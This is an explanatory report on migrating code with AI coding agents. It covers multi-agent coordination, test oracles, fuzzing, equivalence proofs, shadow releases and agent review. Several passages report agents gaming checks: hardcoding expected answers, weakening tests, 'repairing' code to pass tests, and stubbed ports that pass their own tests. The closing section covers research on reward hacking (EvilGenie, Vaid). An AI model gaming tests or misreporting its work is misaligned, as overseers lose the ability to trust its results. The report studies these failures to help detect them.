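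Krieger had no test suite that could run on both versions, so Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on each and compared the results. A separate agent worked on every scenario that failed until all seven passed. Claude then designed its own end-to-end tests and ran them four nights in a row, fixing what broke. The "weekend" presumably doesn't include all of this work. Anthropic gives a count of regressions for Bun but none for Krieger's tool, so this port is better evidence of how to revise the rules than of how reliable the result was.

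### Queuing for the compiler

The two ports also differ in when agents could run the compiler. Krieger's agents ran it each time they translated something, because the TypeScript compiler can check one unit in seconds, but Sumner's agents could not run Rust's build tool during translation, because it takes minutes.

If 64 agents each need a five-minute build and the machine can run only one at a time, the builds take five hours and 20 minutes in total. A single build containing all the agents' edits takes five minutes, which is why Bun had a build daemon for the testing stage.

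Combining the edits makes it harder to tell which agent's edit broke the build, though. If each of 20 patches has a 5% chance of breaking it, the chance that all 20 work together is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so nearly two builds in three would fail. A compiler error usually names the file at fault, so the bad patch may be easy to find. A failed test often doesn't, so the system may have to rebuild with half the patches, then a quarter, until it finds the bad one. Smaller batches waste fewer repairs but need more builds.

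### From equal agents to planners and workers

Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, at first gave its agents much less structure than Sumner or Krieger did. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes the company's experiments with hundreds of agents on one codebase. Lin's team thought that planning everything in advance would be too rigid, so it gave the agents equal status and let them coordinate through a shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status.

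A lock on the file was supposed to prevent two agents from claiming the same task. Only the agent holding the lock could edit the file, so the others had to wait. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it. Others failed while holding it or edited the file without it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three.

This can happen if each agent has to hold the lock for 40% of the time it spends on a task, because the lock can then serve only two and a half agents working at full speed. Adding more agents just makes the queue longer. The 40% is an assumption chosen to match Lin's result, but any single resource that every agent needs, such as a slow build, sets a similar limit.

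Lin's team then removed the lock. Agents could read the file at any time, but an agent's edit failed if another agent had changed the file since it last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents then favoured small, safe edits and none took on the difficult parts, so there was a lot of activity but little progress.

The next design gave the agents different jobs. Planners explored the codebase and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Workers each took one task, finished it and submitted their changes without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and if so, the next cycle started fresh. Lin also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but dropped it because it held up more work than it saved, and the workers could resolve the conflicts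 themselves.

Lin credits this design with solving most of the coordination problems, but his evidence is only a before-and-after account. He doesn't report running the same job under both designs with the same models and prompts. He says the prompts mattered more than the models or the surrounding software, so better prompts may explain some of the improvement.

The design's best-known product was a web browser, for which the agents wrote over a million lines of code from scratch in about a week. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, puts the peak number of agents at about 2,000. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains that Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected imperfections in the code. The project shows that thousands of agents can contribute to one codebase, but some faults that are acceptable in a research project are not acceptable in a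 migration of working software.

Cursor also tried the design on its own product, moving it from Solid to React. The two libraries serve the same purpose and their code can look alike, but React reruns the function that describes a part of the page whenever that part changes, while Solid runs it once. A counter that starts with `let clicks = 0` inside the function therefore keeps its value in Solid but goes back to zero in React each time the function reruns. A test that checks only how the page first appears would miss the difference.

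The agents worked on the Solid-to-React migration for over three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. When Lin wrote about it in January 2026, it had passed CI and some early checks but still needed careful review. A month later, Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) described three agent projects that the company had merged. One moved its video renderer to Rust, and the new version reproduced the old one's images exactly. The Solid-to-React migration was not among the three, but Cursor presented them only as examples.

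That later system also submits a plan for approval before it begins, because a slightly wrong assumption at the start of a long task can ruin all the work that depends on it. Sumner and Krieger put so much effort into their rules for the same reason.

The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Cursor's browser project made about 1,000 commits an hour, and that a newer system reached 1,000 a second. Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code, could not keep up, so Cursor built a replacement. Cursor also ran into what it calls "split-brain design", in which two planners unknowingly make separate decisions about the same thing. Moving decisions from workers to planners reduces the number of agents that can disagree, but doesn't prevent disagreements between planners.

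Cursor attributes the newer system's success less to agents working at the same time than to keeping planning and execution in separate contexts, so that no agent has to keep track of the whole job. If that is right, dividing the work this way would help even if the agents worked one after another.

### The case against parallel writers

Walden Yan, co-founder of Cognition, which sells an agent called Devin, has made the best-known argument against having several agents write code at once. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) bases the argument on two principles, that agents should share context and that every action carries unstated decisions. An agent that writes a function also chooses its name, input format and error handling, and another agent working at the same time may choose differently.

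In Yan's example, agents build a clone of the game *Flappy Bird*. One subagent builds a background that looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, another builds a bird that doesn't match, and the main agent has to combine them. Each subagent has interpreted its instructions reasonably.

Giving every subagent the full history of the work helps, but *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) points out that agents working in parallel still can't see the decisions the others are making at that moment. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, also notes that models make worse decisions as their contexts grow, so giving every agent the full history loses one of the main benefits of having separate agents.

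The objection only partly applies to migrations, because the old program already contains many of these decisions. When the new code keeps the old structure, function names and the division into files can stay the same, and a rulebook of a few hundred lines can settle the general questions. An agent then needs only the rules and its own file, not the history of everybody's work. Krieger's agents couldn't copy the old structure because he was redesigning the program, which may be one reason it took three runs. Even Bun's rulebook left enough undecided about memory that Sumner needed a separate table.

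Yan's position has also changed. In April 2026 he still thought that swarms of freely negotiating agents were "mostly a distraction", but he described narrower arrangements that Cognition now uses. Usually one agent does all the writing, and others review its work or give advice. For larger jobs, a manager divides the task, other agents carry out the parts, and the manager combines the results. His example of a job that might need this is a migration across a dozen services.

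The manager's agents write in parallel, so Yan's current view is closer to Cursor's planners and workers than the title of his 2025 essay suggests. Yan and Cursor disagree mainly about how much the agents should decide among themselves. Yan also observes that the most impressive demonstrations, including Cursor's browser, had a simple test of success that most software lacks. A migration with a good test suite has such a test, so it is one of the jobs where his objection is weakest.

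His account of the manager's failures is still useful for migrations. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well and assumed that the other agents could see what they saw. Agents that learned something other agents needed usually didn't report it. Suppose an agent finds that one service stores dates in local time rather than universal time. If the agents working on services that read those dates don't learn this, they may all translate them wrongly. Anthropic's method uses files instead of messages to share such discoveries. A discovery becomes a rule and the affected batch goes back in the queue, but someone still has to notice that the discovery applies to other code too.

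Cognition also tried having a small, fast model write the code and consult a larger one when it got stuck. The first results were disappointing because the small model often failed to detect when it needed help or work out what to ask. Cursor avoids this problem by having the stronger model plan and cheaper ones carry out the plan. Yan had better results when both models were strong and each handled the work it was best at.

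### One agent against several on equal terms

The clearest reason to use several agents is to save time. At an assumed 80 tokens a second, one agent would have needed about 100 days just to write the 690 million tokens of Bun's port, even if it never waited for a build. Most of the published figures don't show whether several agents also produce better code.

Nordstrom, an American chain of department stores, provides a good example of the difficulty. It was moving 10,000 repositories from GitLab to GitHub, two services that store code and run its builds and tests. The two describe those builds differently, so each repository needed new configuration files. TechTarget's *GitHub Universe* reports how Nordstrom's tool for writing them changed:

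| | One agent | Two agents plus fixed code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of configuration code the tool generated | 54% | 70% |
| Pull requests merged without manual commits | 28% | 40% |

Nordstrom's engineers split the work between two agents and moved part of it into ordinary deterministic code at the same time, so it is unclear how much the split itself helped. In the first version, a single agent extracted the settings from the old files, matched them to their new names and wrote the new files. In the second, deterministic code extracted, matched and filtered the settings, one agent wrote the structure of each new file, and another filled in the settings. Wrongly mapped settings had been among the engineers' main complaints about the first version, so the deterministic code may account for much of the improvement.

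To separate the effect of the second agent from that of the deterministic code, Nordstrom would have had to test one agent and two agents, each with and without that code, on the same repositories. The most informative missing test is a single agent with the deterministic code. If it also reached 40%, the second agent would have added nothing on that measure. Nordstrom didn't particularly need this experiment, because it wanted a better tool and got one. The saving of 15,000 hours is a projection, calculated by multiplying three hours per repository by 5,000 repositories.

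Even a comparison that changes only the number of agents can be misleading if the team uses more tokens. *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes figures from Anthropic's 2025 account of its research assistant, in which agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat. By those figures, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

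A fair comparison would give the single agent the same budget as the team, perhaps by letting it try the job several times. If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. With a reliable test to pick out the successful attempt, the single agent would beat a team that succeeds 60% of the time, and for less money. Extra attempts help little if the same misunderstanding spoils all of them.

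*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools and token budgets. On a financial analysis task that divided easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than the single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Teams also tended to help little, or do harm, once the single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

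According to the study's most quoted numbers, which My Weird Prompts' *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work* repeats, agents working in parallel without communicating amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while teams with an orchestrator amplified them 4.4 times. These can't be ratios of ordinary failure rates, because if a single agent failed on 6% of its tasks, the uncoordinated team would fail on more than 100%. The numbers suggest that a coordinator helps to contain mistakes, but they don't justify multiplying a migration's expected faults by 17.

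None of those tasks was a code migration, and the models date from 2025. The difference between divisible and sequential work is still relevant, because a migration contains both. Agents can translate most files separately once they have the rules, and Sumner used 64 agents for this step. Writing the rules is more like the planning task, since deciding which code frees a piece of memory affects many later decisions. Sumner made most of these decisions with a single model before having other agents look for mistakes.

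## What must be checked before the new code is trusted?

However a team divides the writing, it has to rely on later checks to decide whether to trust the code. Teams usually run the fastest checks first. A compiler takes seconds or minutes, a test suite takes minutes or hours, and a trial in production takes days or weeks. Later checks can catch faults that earlier ones miss, but every check misses some kinds of fault, no matter how often it runs.

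### Compiling

Rust's compiler rejects most memory faults, but it can't check whether the program does what its users need. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes an experiment at Intel that shows this limitation. The experiment was part of a US government programme on translating C to Rust.

One tool used Claude Opus 4.6 to port an example program for libgit2, a library that implements Git's operations. The model did not have access to the program's tests, so it got feedback only from the compiler. It turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust, at roughly 55 cents for each of 4,600 functions, data structures and global variables. The Rust version compiled and contained no `unsafe` code. `git help` worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately.

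One cause was a line that compared the memory addresses of two values instead of the values themselves, which is legal and memory-safe in Rust. Several file operations were still stubs, which also compile. A developer and an agent spent eight hours and $6.50 on repairs, after which `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository. That is very cheap for a program of this size, although `git blame` is the only command with a reported exact match.

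Compiling is an even weaker check when the library version changes in a language like Python. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Environment-in-the-Loop* that the same call to NumPy, a library for numerical work, can succeed under version 1 and fail under version 2 because the library's internal rules have changed. The code looks the same, so somebody has to run it with the new version installed to find the failure.

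### Running the old tests

A program's existing tests check behaviour that somebody once thought important, often because it had broken before. They are the most useful starting point, but a report that all tests passed is meaningful only if the tests ran.

*ORBIT* (2026), a study of C-to-Rust translation, describes an agent that had to port LTRE, a 1,212-line C program for matching text patterns, from a single prompt. The Rust version compiled and passed its tests, but seven functions were missing and six were stubs. The agent had written 12 tests, while the original had about 450. Counting how many of the old functions had a working counterpart and how many of the old tests ran would have exposed these gaps.

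Many tests can't run on the new version because they call internal functions of the old one. For example, a Python test that imports `midpoint` can't call a Rust function without connecting code. A test that starts the program, enters −3 and −4, and checks that the program prints −4 works in either language. Anthropic recommends having agents sort the tests into these two kinds, rewrite the ones that can work from outside the program, and check that the rewriting hasn't weakened them.

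Agents can also write new tests from the old program. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview do this for 68 C libraries of up to 3,500 lines each. Branch coverage, the share of possible outcomes of decisions such as `if` statements that the tests exercise, averaged 88%. The median cost was $4.20 per library. When they used these tests to guide translation, the results were as good as with tests written by experts.

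High test coverage is still weak evidence that the code returns the right answers. A single test of `midpoint` with 3 and 8 runs every line of the function but misses the rounding fault.

### Testing the oracle

The oracle is the test suite or other check used to judge whether the new program behaves correctly. A team should test it before agents rely on it. Anthropic recommends confirming that the oracle passes the old program and fails deliberately broken copies of it. Agents may later "repair" correct code to satisfy a test that fails on the old program, and a test that passes on broken code will also pass on a broken translation.

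Suppose a suite for the Python version of `midpoint` has three tests. They expect 5 for 3 and 8, 5 for 0 and 10, and −3 for −4 and −2. The original passes all three. Someone then makes eight broken copies, each with one fault:

| Deliberate fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtracts instead of adding | Caught |
| Halves only the second number | Caught |
| Rounds up | Caught |
| Always returns 5 | Caught |
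| Drops the minus sign from a negative total | Caught |
| Rounds towards zero | Missed |
| Stores the total in 32 bits | Missed |
| Uses floating-point division, which keeps only about 16 digits | Missed |

The first three tests catch five of the eight faults. A fourth test, which expects −4 for the inputs −3 and −4, catches the rounding fault. A fifth, which uses 9,007,199,254,740,993 for both inputs and expects the same number back, catches the remaining two.

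The five tests still miss a difference between the languages. The corrected Rust version, `(a + b).div_euclid(2)`, passes all of them. But if both inputs are five quintillion, their total is too large for 64 bits, and an ordinary release build of the Rust program returns a negative number. Python's whole numbers have no such limit. A perfect score therefore shows only that the tests catch the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant, and the best ones to plant come from known differences between the two languages.

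Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose a test suite catches 80 of 100 planted faults and has found 40 real faults in a port. If real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, those 40 are about 80% of the total, so about ten remain. The true number is probably higher, because the real faults that tests miss tend to be subtler than planted ones.

### Differential testing and fuzzing

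An ordinary test needs somebody to supply the right answer. Differential testing gives the same input to the old and new programs and compares the results, so any input can serve as a test.

Testing is good at exposing small differences between library functions that seem equivalent. In one program that *ORBIT* translated, the C code used `pow`, which calculates powers with 64-bit numbers even when its inputs have only 32 bits. The agent chose a Rust function that uses 32 bits throughout, so some results near a boundary differed. In another program, the C function `fputs` stopped at the first zero byte in a piece of text, while the Rust replacement wrote all of it. The first translation passed 62.5% of the benchmark's hidden tests and the second passed 75%.

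The comparison of the old and new programs has to include everything that matters to users, such as error messages, exit codes and changes to files, and ignore harmless differences such as the time printed in a log. It can't expose a fault that both programs share.

Fuzzing supplies the inputs automatically. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google's security team combined fuzzing with differential testing to replace the C code in giflib, an image-processing library. The Rust version was as fast as the C version, but the AI translations needed continuing human oversight. Image libraries suit this method because a fuzzer can easily produce millions of files and a program can compare the resulting pixels exactly.

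How well fuzzing works depends heavily on the range of inputs. If a fuzzer picks both inputs to `midpoint` at random between −1,000 and 1,000, about a quarter of the pairs have a negative, odd total, which triggers the rounding fault. The chance that 20 pairs all miss it is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. But no pair in that range can expose the overflow. If the fuzzer draws from all 64-bit numbers instead, about a quarter of the pairs overflow.

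Faults that depend on one particular value, or on an enormous input, are much harder to find this way. Better fuzzers record which branches each input reaches and vary the inputs that reach new ones, but they still test only a sample of what the program can do.

### What a clean pass supports

If a program completes n independent runs without failing, 3/n is an approximate upper bound on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. For example, after 3,000 runs without a failure, the bound is one failure in 1,000 runs. This is because a program that fails on a fraction p of its runs has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing all n, and this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

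A team could use this rule by drawing 3,000 requests at random from its production records and replaying them on the old and new programs. If all the results match, the rate of differences on that kind of traffic is probably below one in 1,000. A service with a million requests a day could still get up to 1,000 of them wrong. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, the team would need to replay three million requests without finding a difference.

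The same rule is not valid for a large test suite. Bun's suite made 1,386,826 individual checks on Linux, and 3/n would put the failure rate below one in 460,000. But the checks are not independent, because each test contains about 23 of them and one fault can make many fail together. They are also not representative, because programmers choose tests to cover features and past bugs, not in proportion to what users do. And the agents had repaired the code until these same tests passed, so a clean result was the condition for stopping.

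The faulty version of `midpoint` passes a million tests that use only positive numbers, so the rule would give it a failure rate below three in a million. But if a tenth of the real calls have a negative, odd total, its actual failure rate is one in ten.

Production records can mislead in a similar way. If 3,000 requests come from 30 customers, and each customer's requests are nearly identical, the sample is closer to 30 independent runs than to 3,000, and the bound is about 10%.

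### Proving that two programs agree

A proof of equivalence can cover every input. One method runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers and produces a formula for each program's result. A solver then searches for inputs that make the formulas differ. For the two versions of `midpoint`, it could find the inputs −3 and −4. If it proves that no such inputs exist, the programs agree wherever the formulas describe them correctly.

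*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to eBPF programs, which are small and run inside the Linux kernel to monitor or control what the system does. A language model translated 115 of them from C to Rust. The tool proved 109 translations equivalent to the originals and three partly equivalent, and the other three were too complex for it to analyse. The proofs don't cover runs that trigger certain safety errors in the C program. eBPF programs are also easier to analyse than most software, because Linux accepts one only if it can establish that the program will finish.

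*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) describes R2C2, a tool that compiles a C program and its Rust translation into LLVM IR, an intermediate language shared by the main C and Rust compilers. An AI agent then writes a proof that the Rust program refines the C program, meaning that anything the Rust program does, the C program could also have done. The proof checker Rocq verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the agent.

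Loops are the hard part because they may run any number of times. Suppose both programs sort a list and then look for duplicates by comparing neighbours. The agent states a fact that holds at the start of each pass, for example that both programs are about to compare the same two neighbours. It then proves that each pass either ends both loops with the same answer or leaves the fact true for the next pass. The proof covers lists of every length, while an older tool that Kim and colleagues tested followed each loop for at most 14 passes.

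R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations correct and found possible differences in 26. It failed on the other seven because they used features it did not support. The average proof attempt took 23 minutes and cost $2.91. But the C programs averaged only 13.3 lines, and the longest had 154.

Of the 26 possible differences, three were real faults. In one, the C program stores the length of a piece of text in 32 bits. If the text has 2^32 + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, so the C program reads three characters while the Rust program reads on and crashes. Neither of the two older tools the researchers tried found a valid example of this fault, and a random fuzzer would be unlikely to produce the four gigabytes of text needed to trigger it. In the other two faults, the Rust program crashes if the computer runs out of memory while the C program returns normally, which many teams would accept.

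The largest program that Kim and colleagues checked was a 312-line image compression library. Proving its reading and writing functions took 12.6 and 7.0 hours, respectively. At the same rate per line, a million lines would take about seven years of continuous work, although many agents could share it. The proofs also depend on the researchers' models of LLVM IR and of each library function, and R2C2 models only a few file-handling functions. For now, proof is most practical for small, important pieces of a large port, such as the code that reads files from untrusted sources.

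### The TRACTOR programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding six teams to automate C-to-Rust translation through a programme called TRACTOR. The teams began work in June 2025, and their goal is code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write (DARPA, *Translating All C to Rust*). Their programme manager, Wallach (2026), argues in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* that producing evidence that the Rust code behaves like the original C is harder than the translation itself. Old programs often lack good tests, and the evidence has to be strong enough to persuade a team to abandon code that works.

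MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams' tools. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness as matching the C program on a set of tests, and states that this is not a proof of equivalence. The laboratory hides the test inputs and expected outputs from the translation tools, so a tool can't adjust its code until the tests pass.

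*ORBIT* reports that the teams' average success rate was 82.2% on the first set of programs, which avoided the hardest features of C. The best team reached 98.7% and the worst 48.0%. The second set adds features such as memory that one function reserves and another releases. Arvinte and Cornelius ran their tool on 80 of these projects, each with 150 to 3,000 lines, and gave the models feedback from tests during translation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 75 of the projects passed all their tests, and with GPT-5.4, 70 did. Stronger models have come out since. TRACTOR's largest project so far is a modified version of libgit2 with about 100,000 lines, which is several hundred times larger than any program that R2C2 has proved correct.

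Other groups are trying to close this gap. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a TRACTOR team's work on an equivalence checker for concurrent programs, which do several things at once and can behave differently depending on timing. Rudra's *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind the Linux system Ubuntu, is funding a three-year project at the University of Bristol that aims to translate hundreds of thousands of lines of code. According to ETN's *Tekoäly muuntaa Ubuntun koodin Rustiksi*, the project will treat AI-written Rust as untrusted until fuzzing and more formal checks show that it behaves like the original.

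These projects also have to decide what "equivalent" means when the C program breaks the rules of C. If a C version of `midpoint` adds two numbers whose total is too large, the language allows the program to do anything, which programmers call undefined behaviour. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, the Rust version may then do anything too, including crash. Okhravi and colleagues want the Rust version to match what the compiled C program does, because users have only seen the compiled program. They currently leave such cases out of the automatic scores, though. A team should check which definition a tool uses before relying on its proof.

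### Shadow mode at GitLab

In shadow mode, the new code receives real requests and records its answers, while the system still acts on the old code's answers. This removes the need to choose representative inputs, but it can't fully test what happens when the new code acts on its answers. GitLab (2026), which sells some of the agents involved, is unusually frank about this limitation.

GitLab was replacing part of its rate limiter, which counts how often someone does something and rejects requests above a limit. The old system had 121 keys, each for one kind of action, such as signing in or posting a note. Three engineers and several agents moved the keys in groups to a shared library. The engineers controlled the rollout with feature flags, which turn code on or off without a new release.

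The first group had five busy keys. On 4 May 2026, the team raised the new system's share of traffic from 1% to 10% and then 50%, and the next day to 100%. The old and new limiters agreed throughout. Bob Van Landuyt, one of the engineers, suspected this was because little traffic was reaching the limits, and set out to generate traffic that did.

He was right to be suspicious, because if one request in 100,000 exceeds a limit, a broken limiter that never rejects anything still matches the old one 99.999% of the time. Three million requests would include only about 30 over the limit. Even if the two limiters matched on all 30, the 3/n rule would show only that the error rate for such requests is below 10%.

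The second group covered 95 places in the code. It ran in shadow mode for days and seemed to agree with the old limiter before the team let it enforce the limits. Some users who were not logged in then began to see a general error. On one code path, the new limiter had to fit three pieces of text into two slots, and the wrong one overwrote the identifier it needed. The team turned enforcement off immediately and released a fix two days later. GitLab says the fault affected a tiny share of users for a short time.

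The shadow comparison had flagged this key, but the dashboard did not distinguish structural faults from ordinary disagreement, so the team moved to 100% without acting on the warning. Agreement had been weak evidence in the first group because few requests tested the limits, but in the second group the overall impression of agreement was wrong. The team could have avoided the failure by requiring an explanation for every persistent difference before turning on enforcement.

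Shadow mode also gives no information about code that nobody has migrated. On 15 May, an audit found that the planned groups had missed 17 of the 121 keys, so the team added a sixth group. Neither the agents nor the engineers had kept a running count against the full list.

Running both systems at once can also overload a database. The one that held the counts had some spare capacity, but not enough for twice the load. In other migrations, some actions may not be safe to repeat, such as charging a customer's card. The new code then has to record the charge it would have made, so the part that makes the charge isn't tested for real until release.

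### Gradual release and rollback

A gradual release starts by running the new code for a small share of users. This can reveal faults that appear only in real use, but it exposes some users to them.

A release to a small share of users will often miss rare faults. Suppose a service has a million users and a fault affects one in 50,000 of them. A release to 1% reaches 10,000 people, and there is about an 18% chance that any of them has the problem. A release to 50% would include about ten people who have it. The team also has to run each stage long enough to include infrequent events, such as monthly billing.

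Rollback means returning to the old code when something goes wrong. GitLab's engineers could do this immediately because they had kept the old limiter behind a flag. Rollback is harder if the new program has changed stored data. If the old program can't read files written by the new one, turning it back on may make matters worse. A team should practise a rollback using data that the new program has written, and keep the old code until it no longer expects to need it.

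### What behavioural tests leave out

A program can match the old one on every test and still be less secure. Wallach gives the example of a short C program that copies a password into an eight-byte buffer. It accepts the right password and rejects an ordinary wrong one, so it passes the obvious tests. But a long enough password overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the program records whether the login succeeded, and the program lets the user in. The Rust translation, made by Google's Gemini model, removes this fault. A strict differential test with long passwords would report this fix as a regression.

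Behavioural tests also tend to miss problems with speed and memory use unless someone sets limits for them. TRACTOR measures both separately, repeating the runs to reduce the effects of chance. A port that takes twice as long to give the right answer may be fine for a tool someone uses once a week but unacceptable for a busy server.

Maintainability is harder to measure. Lincoln Laboratory combines automatic analysis with human grading, partly because working code can be strangely structured. In one translation, a TRACTOR team's tool produced a safe Rust function and an `unsafe` wrapper that should have called it but instead contained its own complete implementation. Okhravi and colleagues found this by examining the code. Tests that call the wrapper can all pass without running the safe function, and a programmer who later fixes a bug in the safe function will see no effect.

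Old bugs force awkward choices, because a faithful port preserves them. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, used AI to extract business rules from a sports data company's old code. It warns that even a complete specification can carry forward an old bug or an outdated rule. It had human experts review the extracted rules so that the company could decide which to keep.

Dasu and colleagues found nine bugs in the original eBPF programs, and developers have since fixed eight of them. Two of the bugs exposed kernel addresses that Linux hides from attackers, so there was no good reason to keep them. The case for fixing others was less clear. For example, two programs cut command names short because they used the size of an address instead of the size of the name. Fixing this would break any monitoring script that searches for the shortened names.

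The simplest policy is to preserve harmless old bugs during the migration and fix them afterwards in separate changes. Any difference between the two programs then signals a possible error in the port, and users can object to a particular fix without rejecting the whole migration. This isn't always possible, because safe Rust can't reproduce some memory faults. Dasu and colleagues' tool therefore stops the translation and reports the case when a language model judges that a difference comes from a bug in the original. A person still has to confirm the model's judgement.

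## Can agents be relied on to check one another's work?

A test exposes a fault only if one of the test's inputs triggers it. But a reviewer who knows how division works in Python and Rust can find the rounding fault in `midpoint` just by reading the code. In the largest migrations, people can read only a fraction of the new code, so teams assign most of the reading to other agents.

In adversarial review, the orchestrator starts a second agent and tells it to find reasons why a change is wrong. The reviewer gets the edited lines, and sometimes the old file and the rulebook. It returns a list of objections, each with the line at fault and the likely consequence. A fixer, or the agent that wrote the code, then makes corrections. The change passes review when the reviewer has no more objections or the orchestrator reaches a limit on rounds.

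The reviewer needs a separate context because the writer's context contains the reasoning behind the mistake. Suppose the writer wrongly noted early on that Rust's `/` does the same job as Python's `//`. If that agent checks its own work, it reads the note again beside the code, and the code looks right. A new agent has to work out what `/` does. Sumner removed the same influence by withholding the implementer's reasoning from Bun's reviewers. The reviewer is told to find faults because language models tend to agree with whatever view they are given.

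A reviewer that sees only the change also can't find problems outside it, such as a file that nobody translated or a function elsewhere in the codebase that depends on `midpoint` rounding down.

Habibi, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CodeMeepo* that an agent that writes both a translation and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into both, so the tests pass even though the port is wrong. They also don't want the agent that explains a failed test to be able to weaken that test.

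Human review has become a bottleneck, which is the practical argument for having agents check one another's work. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports on a study of more than 700 companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. After companies adopted coding agents, the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, and the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back nearly doubled. By March 2026, 80% of the companies had an AI review tool, but agents wrote only 23% of review comments and took part in 10.8% of pull requests. Bloomberg's engineers, by contrast, refused to let a model validate changes.

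### Shared blind spots

Suppose a port contains 1,000 faults and two reviewers each catch 80% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer catches 80% of the 200 faults that the first missed, so the pair misses 40 faults, or 4%.

Suppose that two reviewers check code with 1,000 faults. Neither can detect 100 of them, and each independently catches 80% of the other 900. Together they miss those 100 and 4% of the other 900, or 36, for a total of 136 faults (13.6%).

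Some of this increase arises because each reviewer now catches only 72% of all faults. If each found eight-ninths of the visible faults, and so caught 80% of all faults, the pair would miss 10% + 0.9 × (1/9)², or 11.1%. That is still nearly three times the share that independent reviewers would miss.

Adding more reviewers soon stops helping:

| Reviewers | Missed if fully independent | Missed with a 10% shared blind spot |
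|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.1% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, adding a third reduces the missed faults from 136 to about 107. A fuzzing run that found half of the faults in that blind spot, and no others, would instead reduce them to 86.

Comparing the reviewers' lists won't reveal the blind spot. Each reviewer finds 720 faults, and 576 appear on both lists, so each has found 80% of the other's faults. Together they miss 136 faults, but a team might assume that each reviewer catches 80% of all faults, and so estimate that there were 900 in total and that 36 remain. Planting known faults gives a better estimate, provided that some are of the kinds that models overlook.

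Reviewers can miss the same mistakes because they run the same model or have the same information. A wrong rule in the rulebook can mislead every reviewer that relies on it, even if their models come from different companies. A team can reduce this problem by giving one reviewer the rulebook and another only the old and new code. For a similar reason, Anthropic recommends having each reviewer of the rulebook look for a different kind of mistake.

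### How many faults model reviewers find

The best recent measurement comes from Anthropic, which sells the models it tested. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a benchmark of 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. Researchers gave a model the code from before each fix. The model had three runs at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. It got credit for a bug if any input produced different results in the fixed and unfixed versions.

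Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs when it reviewed the source code alone, and 20 when the researchers also gave it the rule that the code was supposed to obey.

A migration reviewer's position is somewhere between these two conditions, because the old program contains the rules but nothing marks the ones the new program is likely to break. A reviewer told to "find faults in this change" has to think of rounding for itself, whereas the instruction to "check every division that could have a negative result" gives it the rule. The gap between 11 and 20 therefore suggests that a list of known differences between the languages could help a reviewer more than a general instruction to be sceptical.

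Newer models did much better in the harder condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain some of the improvement, because the most recent models could describe many of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found zero, one and five, respectively. The improvement is still clear, but Mythos 5.2 missed four.

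Model reviewers seem better at recognising deliberate cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems that they could easily pass by writing the expected answers into the code. The researchers compared a model judge with human reviewers and found the judge highly effective in clear cases. They also set aside up to ten tests for each problem without telling the agents, but these tests added little to what the judge had found.

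There is some evidence that a model does not go easy on code from another copy of itself, at least when the offence is obvious. In one experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a reviewer running the same model as the agents that wrote the code approved only one of 172 cheating submissions. However, each of those submissions broke a written rule. A subtle translation error leaves more room for favouritism, because the reviewer has to judge whether the code is wrong at all.

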